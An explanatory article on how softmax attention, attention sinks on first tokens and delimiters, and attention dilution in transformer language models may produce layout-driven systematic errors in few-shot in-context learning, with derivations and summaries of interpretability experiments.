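# Attention sinks, softmax normalisation and systematic errors in in-context learning

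## How a language model reads examples in its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the parameters it learned in training. To sort film reviews by sentiment, for example, a user can paste in a few labelled reviews, add an unlabelled one, and let the model continue the text. Most models that do this are transformers, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Inside a transformer, units called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier piece of text, which sets how much that piece counts towards the next word. Each head's weights add up to one. Researchers have linked two patterns to that fixed total. Heads give large weights to pieces of text with almost no content, such as the very first one, and the weight on any single example tends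 to shrink as examples accumulate. It is less clear whether either pattern shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given a row of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Here is a small prompt of the kind in question:

```
A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive
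Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
The whole cast is superb. Sentiment: positive
The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment:
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, which is an input with its answer. The last line contains the test input, and the correct continuation is "negative". A prompt with a handful of demonstrations is called few-shot, and one with dozens to thousands is called many-shot.

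Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what sort of text to expect and how the sequence was laid out. So the model may not be inferring a rule from the three labelled lines and applying it to the fourth. The result covers older models and fairly easy tasks, but it makes layout a natural place to look for the causes of error.

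### One attention head at the last token

The model makes its prediction at the final colon in the prompt. Every token has a vector (a list of numbers), which starts as a learned code for that token and changes as it passes through the model's layers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in total.

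*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position a residual stream. This vector is the sum of the token's original code and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Attention heads and feed-forward networks compute from this sum and add their results to it. Feed-forward networks process each position separately, so the three labelled reviews can affect the model's prediction at the colon only through attention.

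Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector of token $j$, and let $i$ be the final colon. A head first multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query vector $q_i$ encodes what kind of token would be useful at position $i$. The key vector $k_j$ encodes what token $j$ offers as a match, and the value vector $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ passes on if it receives weight. The head then computes an attention score for each token by comparing the query vector with that token's key vector:

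$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each of the two vectors (64 in the original transformer). Without the division, longer vectors would tend to give larger scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum of all the terms makes the weights add up to one. Last, the head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the colon:

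$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The other heads in the layer add their own terms. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the colon into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose that one head at the colon gives equally high scores to the three label tokens and very low scores to everything else. Each label then has a weight of about one third. If the value vectors in this head raise the probability of the label they come from, the head pushes the prediction toward "positive" about twice as strongly as toward "negative", because two of the three demonstrations are positive. But the new review complains about the plot, so the correct label is "negative". A head whose scores also depended on how similar each demonstration's review is to the new one would put more weight on the second label and do better.

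The sums above run only over tokens up to position $i$ because of the causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax and so makes its weight exactly zero. The second demonstration can therefore draw on the first, but not the reverse, and only the last line can draw on all three. Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order, so transformers also need a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to each token's initial vector, while many later models include position directly in the attention score.

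Many models also place a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of the prompt. The mask lets that token attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same for every prompt. All later tokens can attend to it.

### Copying from earlier demonstrations

Induction heads are one well-studied way that language models use earlier text. Elhage and colleagues first described them in transformers with two layers and no feed-forward networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. When token A appears again, the head attends to the token B that followed A earlier and raises the probability that B comes next.

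This takes two heads in different layers. In the running prompt, a head in an early layer adds to each label's vector the information that the label follows a colon. A head in a later layer, working at the final colon, can then find the three labels by matching on that information. One layer would not be enough because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Exact matching of this kind would only reproduce the mix of labels in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models use a looser version, in which A and its earlier counterpart need only be similar, and that this looser copying accounts for most in-context learning.

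Their evidence for that larger claim was causal in small models but mostly correlational in big ones, and later work has weakened the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task, mattered most. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

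The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of their models. The task also matters. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. That experiment used synthetic token sequences, in which only the earlier tokens help predict the next one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or meanings, and argue that the latter may matter more for in-context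 learning in general. Sorting film reviews probably uses several of these mechanisms at once, so the toy head that copies labels illustrates only one of them.

### What a fixed total of one implies

The first consequence is that an attention head must assign its weight to some token, even when none of the tokens available to it is relevant. Subtracting 10 from every score in the softmax formula leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor $e^{-10}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and they add up to one even if every score is low.

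In trained models, much of the attention weight goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large weight from many positions regardless of their relevance. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, list first tokens and delimiters among the usual sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token. The weights from each position must sum to one, but this does not explain why training produces sinks, because a head with no relevant tokens to attend to could instead spread its weight evenly over the prompt.

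The second consequence is dilution, the fall in a token's attention weight as more tokens enter the softmax. Every new token adds a positive term to the denominator, so if the old tokens' scores stay the same, their weights all fall. In the toy head, adding a fourth labelled review whose label has the same score lowers the weight on each existing label from a third to a quarter. In a real model the old scores may change, because extra demonstrations also change the vectors of the tokens after them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, the weight on every token must eventually approach zero as the input grows.

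Four labels with a quarter of the attention weight each still hold all of it between them, so if they agree, the head's output is much the same as with fewer labels. Smaller shares become a problem when the useful information is in one or two tokens and the rest of the prompt takes weight away from them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters get worse at copying a random sequence as the distance to the repeated part grows. Dilution would produce that pattern, but distance also changes the position encoding, and the measurement does not separate the two effects.

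Both consequences tie attention weights to the number of tokens, which token comes first and where the line breaks fall, all of which one can see without understanding the reviews. This makes systematic error possible. An error is systematic here if its direction can be predicted from the layout of the prompt, meaning the number, order, position or separators of the demonstrations. For example, if moving the negative demonstration to the end of the list made models answer "negative" too often for every kind of test input, one could predict the error before running the model. If the same move changed many answers in different directions, with no discernible rule, the model would be sensitive to order but not systematically wrong. A model run without random sampling will normally give the same wrong answer to the same prompt every time, but this repetition alone does not make the error systematic,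 because it doesn't help predict the model's answer to a new prompt.

### Attention weight and influence

To show that a sink or dilution causes a systematic error, researchers must show that layout changes the attention weights, that the changed weights alter what the model computes, and that this alteration moves the answer in a particular direction. There is good evidence for the first step, but few experiments have followed the effect through to the answer. This gap is easy to miss because attention weights are simple to plot and seem to show what the model used.

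They are a poor map. Elhage and colleagues stress that which token a head attends to and what it moves from that token are separate matters, fixed by different matrices. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) accordingly proposed measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction. Let $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$ be what token $j$ would add to the residual stream at full weight, and $o_i$ the output of the whole attention layer at position $i$. The contribution of token $j$ through one head is then

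$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

A token with a large attention weight contributes little if its value vector is short or at right angles to the output. If the vector points away from the output, the contribution is negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contribution across all tokens. The share was 7.9% for the first token, which is usually the sink, and 45% for the remaining tokens.

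Contribution is by definition a product that includes the attention weight, so those percentages show only how poorly the weight alone approximates that product. As a more independent check, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse four models became at predicting text. In all four, zeroing the tokens ranked highest by contribution harmed prediction more than zeroing those ranked highest by attention weight. They left out sink tokens because zeroing those is disruptive for other reasons.

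As an attention sink, the first token can receive a lot of weight and have little influence, but that influence can still matter for prediction. In a head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest value vector, so the head added almost nothing to the residual stream when it gave that token nearly all its weight. But when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in the layers of Llama where sinks appear, prediction got steadily worse. Though short, those vectors pointed slightly against the value vectors of other tokens and cancelled part of those tokens' effect.

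Even contribution only measures what a head adds at one layer. Later layers may amplify that addition, leave it unused or cancel it; Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote. Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer. By the middle of the model, the vector at the first "positive" may carry a good deal of information about the warm and funny film. A head can therefore use the review by attending to that label, and a low weight on the review's own words doesn't show that the model didn't use them. To find out whether the second demonstration influenced the answer, one has to remove it, move it or alter what the heads take from it, and see whether "negative" becomes less likely.

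## Why attention heads put weight on the first token

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to run on endless text with limited memory, and tried keeping only the most recent tokens. Prediction collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. In Llama-2-7B, they found that heads in all but the lowest two layers gave the opening token a lot of weight, whether or not it was relevant. To test whether the meaning of the opening mattered, they gave Llama-2-13B the latest 1,020 tokens of a long book, preceded by either the book's first four tokens or four line breaks. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.40 with the original tokens and 5.60 with the line breaks, so the position of those tokens mattered much more than their content.

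Xiao and colleagues attribute the weight on the first token to the causal mask and the requirement that attention weights sum to one. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to, so it is the easiest to train as a place for unneeded weight. Most later work has built on this explanation, but the explanation doesn't cover how this arrangement benefits the head or what the first token adds to the head's output.

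### A head with nothing to add

Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight there, and otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. At most positions, the head has nothing to contribute. If it spread its weight evenly in those cases, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, which is noise as far as apostrophes are concerned. It can avoid this by attending to a token with a high score for almost every query vector and a value vector close to zero. Researchers call the result a no-op, after the processor instruction that does nothing, and a no-op sink is a sink with a near-zero value vector.

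The first token's score acts as a threshold that a match has to beat to switch such a head on. For example, suppose 99 ordinary tokens each score 0 and the first token scores 9.2. The first token then gets $e^{9.2}/(e^{9.2}+99)$, or about 99% of the weight, and the head writes almost nothing. Now suppose one ordinary token is a match and scores 12.2. It takes about 95% of the weight, the first token's share falls to 5%, and the head writes the matching token's value vector at nearly full strength.

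A head could also produce a zero output by letting several value vectors cancel, but this stops working once most of the weight is on one token. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a bound for this case. If the sink has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$ and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then

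$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 99% of its weight on the sink and outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about 1% as long as the longest value vector. In a separate experiment, a single head was trained to output zero for some inputs and copy the others. In every run tested, it learned to produce zero by using one token with a near-zero value vector, never by making larger value vectors cancel out.

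Trained language models show the same pattern. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its key vectors are also short, which ought to lower its scores, but the scores are high because other tokens' query vectors point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key vector. The key vector thus works like a constant added to one score, which is why Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a bias term.

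In the Llama and Qwen families, the first token has almost the same key vector whatever word it is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies a fixed linear map to it. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward network amplifies, leaving a few entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Before each attention layer, these models rescale every residual-stream vector to a standard length. The huge entries dominate the rescaled vector and shrink everything else to almost nothing, so different first tokens end up with almost the same vector.

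The huge entries can produce a sink, but sinks can also form without them. When Sun and colleagues added an extra rescaling step to a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves, the largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. The size of the heads had a larger effect. Only 4.1% of heads had a sink when the query and key vectors had 8 dimensions, compared with 46.0% when they had 128. Sun and colleagues argue that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key vector from the others.

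### When softmax requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model must have a sink to solve one kind of task. The evidence above doesn't establish this, since training might simply prefer one solution among several. In the task, each sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence token that has no content. The other tokens carry random content, and one of them also carries a trigger mark. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the first when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. This task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does.

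Let $j$ be the position of the trigger, and let the loss be the largest error that the model makes at any position on any possible input. For a model with a single attention layer, the theorem states that for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero there is a loss small enough to guarantee that

$$\Pr\left(\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \ne j\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

A model that does the task almost perfectly must put almost all its attention weight on the first token at every position except the trigger.

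The argument is by contradiction. The first token can attend only to itself, and the head must output zero there, so that token's value vector has to be close to zero. Suppose that at some other non-trigger position, where the output must also be zero, the head often puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token. Ran-Milo rules out cancellation by reducing the problem to very short sequences, so the ordinary token's value vector must be close to zero as well. The same would have to hold for a range of tokens with different content. But at the trigger, the head needs those value vectors to compute the average. If they are all close to zero, the head gives nearly the same output for tokens that require different outputs, and the loss cannot be small.

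For models with several layers, the result is weaker and guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink, at one or more non-trigger positions. Both theorems assume a single head per layer and no feed-forward networks or residual connections. They also assume independent random content, a clean trigger mark and near-perfect performance in the worst case. No trained language model meets all these conditions. With several heads, for instance, one head could cancel what another writes. Ran-Milo also trained small models with several heads and residual connections on the same task, and these developed sinks too. However, in a model with four layers of four heads, one head put almost no weight on the first token.

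The sink depends largely on the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo showed that a head can solve the task with no weight on the first token if it replaces the exponential with a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to a fixed total. In the proof, the sink falls on the first token because it is the only token in the task without content. Real prompts contain other tokens with little content, such as line breaks, which can also serve as sinks.

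### Sinks that write something

A sink with an ordinary-sized value vector shows the same bright column in an attention map as other sinks, but every position that attends to it receives roughly the same vector, scaled by the attention weight. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting. They produced it deliberately by training a two-layer transformer to pick out one source token and add a rotated copy of its content to every position. One layer learned to put most of its attention weight on the source, whose value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

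They tell the types apart by measuring the length of the sink's value vector, compared with those of other tokens, and the rank of the head's update. A value vector with a length close to zero points to a no-op sink. To find the rank, we stack what the head writes at each position into a matrix, one row per position. A broadcast sink makes every row a multiple of the same vector, so a rank near one, together with a value vector of ordinary length, points to a broadcast.

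Fesser and colleagues found both types in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The no-op sinks appeared in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. The broadcast sinks appeared in deeper layers and had value vectors of ordinary length and updates of rank one. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero made little difference to the model's final vectors, while giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector did a lot of damage, but replacing it with the sink's value vector from another image did far less. So broadcast sinks seem to add mostly the same vector for every image, and may carry little information about the particular one.

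All of these tests on trained models used vision transformers, which have no causal mask, so the first position has no special status in them. In DINOv2-G and two similar models, the main sink was a special summary token in early layers and shifted to image patches in later ones. The measurements should carry over to language models, but the proportions of the two types may well differ. The short value vectors in LLaMA3-8B suggest that first-token sinks in language models are mostly no-ops, though Cunningham and Muça Cirone's experiment with Llama showed that they are not perfect ones.

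### Keeping tokens distinct

The no-op account concerns a single head. Barbero and colleagues consider the whole network and argue that sinks limit mixing between tokens. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with a weighted average of others. After many layers of averaging, or over a very long context, the vectors can become so similar that the model loses the differences between tokens. Weight on the first token slows this down because it leaves less weight for mixing the others.

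They support this with a bound on how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \, \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A path is a route from $i$ to $j$ that passes through one position per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for one step of the route, summed over all heads, plus a small term for staying in place. $C$ limits how much any layer can stretch a vector. The first token attends only to itself, so no route from a later token can pass through it. Attention weight on the first token therefore shrinks the terms in the sum. The bound is only an upper limit, and the proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes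 them.

To see the effect in a real model, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. This fits the account, but some of the extra spread may have occurred because Gemma wasn't trained on text without that token. The researchers' own small models performed badly without it if it had always come first in training.

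The account also predicts more sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads to do the mixing. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average at 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. (The reported figure of "almost 80%" for Llama 405B seems to come from this measurement, so it would be a share of heads, not of the total weight.) Because the three models differ in depth, width and number of heads, we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters.

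### Do long training texts produce sinks?

If sinks limit mixing, training on longer sequences should also produce more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the sequence length. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and the share of heads with sinks rose with sequence length before levelling off.

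Sun and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changed which positions counted towards the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

| Positions that counted towards the loss | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% |
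| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% |

Changing the maximum length made little difference, but sinks became rare once the early positions no longer counted. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head that puts weight on the first token can ignore distant text when only nearby words matter.

Most of this conflict may come from differences between the set-ups. Barbero and colleagues varied the maximum context length and always trained on the early positions. Sun and colleagues did the same only in the top three rows of the table, where sinks are common throughout. Their shortest setting was 256 tokens, twice the length at which Barbero and colleagues saw almost no sinks, and they trained on 20 times as much text. Barbero and colleagues also found that sinks build up during training and then level off, so the larger models may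 have reached that plateau at every length.

The low figures in the other four rows may be partly due to how both groups count sinks. They follow Gu and colleagues, who count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the weight on average over a text of 64 tokens. Sun and colleagues accept any token in the first half of the text. In the runs that left out early positions, all 64 of those tokens were at positions where the model had never had to predict anything, so the count would have missed a sink at position 3,000, for example. The residual stream gives a hint that heads did use later sinks. Its largest entries were about eight to eleven times their usual size in three of those four runs and nearly double in the fourth, although such entries and sinks can occur separately. Measuring the weight on the first token at the later positions would settle the question.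 For now, the experiment shows that sinks at the start of a text depend on training there, but it doesn't rule out that long contexts encourage sinks further on.

### What a sink does to the other tokens

A sink matters for in-context learning if it changes which demonstrations influence the answer. The following derivation uses only the softmax formula, not measurements, to partly determine whether it does.

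Let $a$ be the weight that a head at position $i$ gives to the sink. The other tokens share the remaining $1-a$. Dividing each of their weights by $1-a$ gives a new set that adds up to one:

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-a} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne \text{sink}} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These are exactly the weights that softmax would give if the sink were not there, because the sink's score has dropped out. The weighted sum of value vectors then splits in two:

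$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j = a\, v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \beta_{ij} v_j$$

With a perfect no-op sink, $v_{\text{sink}}$ is zero, so the first term vanishes and the head writes what it would have written without the sink, multiplied by $1-a$. In the toy head that copies labels from the film-review prompt, a no-op sink that takes 70% of the weight reduces the weight on each label from a third to a tenth. The head still pushes towards "positive" twice as strongly as towards "negative", but both pushes are 30% as strong as before. Within one head, a no-op sink can't change the relative weights of the demonstrations, however much weight it takes.

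Bias can still enter if the sink's value vector is not zero, if its weight changes with the content or length of the prompt, or if the sink token has content of its own.

If $v_{\text{sink}}$ is not zero, the head adds $a\,v_{\text{sink}}$ whatever the demonstrations contain. Even a short vector can matter, because $a$ is often close to one. Suppose that, with full weight, the sink would push the answer towards "negative" by 0.2 and the rest of the prompt would push it towards "positive" by 1. With $a = 0.9$, the sink contributes 0.18 towards "negative" and the rest only 0.1 towards "positive", so the head pushes towards "negative" overall. If the sink is a beginning-of-sequence token, $v_{\text{sink}}$ is the same for every prompt, so it would always push in the same direction. That would be a systematic error in the sense used here, unless other parts of the model had learned to correct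 for it. The experiments on broadcast sinks in vision transformers make a constant push plausible, but they did not involve labels or demonstrations.

A change in $a$ affects how much the head contributes relative to other heads and to what is already in the residual stream. For example, if the sink takes more weight in heads that copy labels, the answer will depend less on the demonstrations and more on what the model would have predicted without them. Prompt length alone can change $a$. In the earlier example, a sink with a score of 9.2 had 99% of the weight against 99 tokens with scores of 0. Against 9,900 such tokens it has only half, so a head that added almost nothing now adds the average of the whole prompt at half strength. This assumes that the scores stay the same, but Gu and colleagues did find that fewer heads pass the sink threshold as texts get longer.

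The content of the prompt also changes $a$. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues (2024) in which a head in Llama 2 7B puts almost all its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text but spreads its attention widely on code. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) identified the first layer at which at least half the heads gave the opening token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. In Qwen3 this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for the other 40. The same demonstrations might therefore have more or less influence depending on whether the prompt is laid out as prose or as code, though neither study measured the effect on answers.

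In the remaining case, there is no beginning-of-sequence token and the prompt opens with a demonstration. In the film-review prompt the sink would be the word "A", or the label "positive" if each line began with its label. The findings of Sun and colleagues suggest that, for most models, this doesn't give the first demonstration extra influence. When they placed each token of the vocabulary at the start of a text, over 98% developed the huge entries in all seven models they tested. Rescaling then makes the attention heads' inputs nearly identical for different first tokens, so the sink's large weight would carry almost no information about the label. If anything, the opening label may be harder to read than the later ones, unless the tokens after it pick up its content in the early layers, before the huge entries appear. These entries appear in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and the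 seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B, so the number of layers available for this differs between models.

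## Why weight collects on delimiters and label words

In attention maps of few-shot prompts, line breaks, colons and label words often show the same bright columns as the first token. A line break after a demonstration could be a no-op sink, which receives attention weight but passes on no information. Or it could have gathered information about the demonstration that other positions read by attending to it. The attention weights look the same in both cases, but preventing a head from attending to the line break would have different effects.

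Suppose a head at the final colon of the film-review prompt gives 50% of its weight to the line break after the second review ("Two hours I will never get back"). Each of the three labels gets 10%, and the other 20% goes to tokens that support neither answer. If the line break is a no-op sink, hiding it from the head doubles the other weights, which doubles the head's effect, but the head still pushes towards "positive" by two to one.

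Now suppose that the line break holds a summary of the second demonstration, and that its value vector pushes towards "negative" as strongly as the label's does. The head then correctly favours "negative", with a strength of 0.6 against 0.2 for "positive". Hiding the line break leaves 0.2 for "negative" and 0.4 for "positive", so the head favours the wrong answer. The error is predictably away from the label of the demonstration that lost its summary.

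### Delimiters that act as sinks

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, ran models from 11 families on long solutions to maths problems. They looked for tokens whose residual-stream vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's (cosine similarity above 0.95). Some of these tokens became sinks in the same early layer as the first token and remained sinks through the rest of the network. Others, which the paper calls secondary sinks, behaved like ordinary tokens until a later layer, usually near the middle of the network, and then acted as sinks for 2 to 22 layers. Secondary sinks received less weight than the first token and appeared at about the depth where the first token's share was lowest. Most were tokens with little meaning of their own. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% were line breaks and about 14% were the digit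 1.

In a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, all 75 secondary sinks found in 30 solutions formed in layer 22. A feed-forward network there turned their vectors towards the first token's direction and made them much longer. From then on their value vectors, like the first token's, were shorter than those of ordinary tokens, so the secondary sinks look like no-op sinks.

This would also limit what a line break can pass on. After the rescaling that precedes each attention layer, two vectors that point in almost the same direction produce almost the same value vector, whatever information the tokens gathered earlier. But some information could survive if the directions don't match perfectly. At a similarity of 0.95, the part of the line break's vector at right angles to the first token's direction still has 31% of the vector's length. Heads in earlier layers, where the line break is still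 an ordinary token, could also read a summary from it.

Models differ greatly in how many secondary sinks they have. Wong and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1-8B. Across the 30 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base had 86, about three per solution, while Qwen3-32B had 33,727, more than 1,100 per solution. A few-shot prompt is a different kind of text, so we can't infer from these counts how many of its line breaks would become sinks. Wong and colleagues also leave open whether secondary sinks affect performance.

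Some sinks later in a text may act more like broadcast sinks. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a mechanism, "catch, tag, release", in which several sinks each attract the attention of some tokens and leave a mark on them. In one early head with two sinks, the tokens' outputs clustered by which sink they had attended to, and the same clusters appeared in the residual stream at deeper layers. If line breaks in the film-review prompt worked this way, each could mark the tokens after it as belonging to the same review, and later heads could use the marks to keep the reviews apart. The clusters show that such marks exist, but not that a model uses them to choose an answer.

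### Labels that store their demonstrations

The best-known early evidence that tokens gather information about their demonstrations concerns labels. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four classification tasks. Blocking attention from the labels to earlier text in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect. The experiment measured how often the answers stayed the same, not their accuracy.

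In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues let the model process the demonstrations and then kept only its vectors for the labels and for template words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, and GPT2-XL's from 51.9% to 45.0%. When the models saw only the text of those labels and template words, without the reviews or other inputs, GPT-J's accuracy was 40.8% and GPT2-XL's was 38.8%. The stored vectors therefore held information about the inputs. Vectors for words other than the labels also held some of this information, since GPT-J reached 52.3% when the label vectors were replaced with those for the best of 20 random sets of words.

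"Label Words are Anchors" also reports an experiment that changed the attention weights on labels directly. Each label's weight in each head was multiplied by a number learned from four extra examples per class. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, and its accuracy on film reviews from 61.3% to 90.1%. Adding the extra examples to the prompt as demonstrations instead reduced the average to 46.9%. The multipliers are the same for every test input, so they may have corrected a constant preference for one label, which would be a systematic error. They could also have helped by strengthening the heads that read labels best.

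*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how the information reaches the labels. It found that the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:", represents the demonstration's text better than the label does. Heads in Llama 3 and Falcon models then copy this information to the label, whether or not the label is correct. Disabling the steps of this process seriously harmed performance. Tokens in general, not only labels, received information from the ones before them, so a line break straight after a label would be in a good position to receive a summary.

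The GPT-2 and GPT-J results are now mainly of historical interest, but Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that labels play a similar role in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each demonstration was a sentence, an arrow and a label, often a made-up word such as "foo" or "bar". They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, then copied keys or values from one run into the other to measure how much of the difference in the answer this transferred. They measured effects in nats on the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

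When the two labels were exchanged throughout the prompt, the labels' value vectors in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B accounted for 86% of the effect. Keeping the labels but replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the labels' key vectors in those layers accounted for 2.35 nats of the drop. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by 0.08 nats. So later heads find the right demonstration through the label's key vector, which reflects the class of the sentence, and copy the answer from the label's value vector. Gao and Gao found heads that carry the class directly from the words of the sentence to the label, rather than through the colon.

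The heads that read these labels also use the first token as a sink. In a prompt with four demonstrations and four different labels, one such head gave the first token 91% of its weight. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still find a label that occurred once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated. In the film-review prompt, "positive" occurs twice, so by this rule the model could also find "negative".

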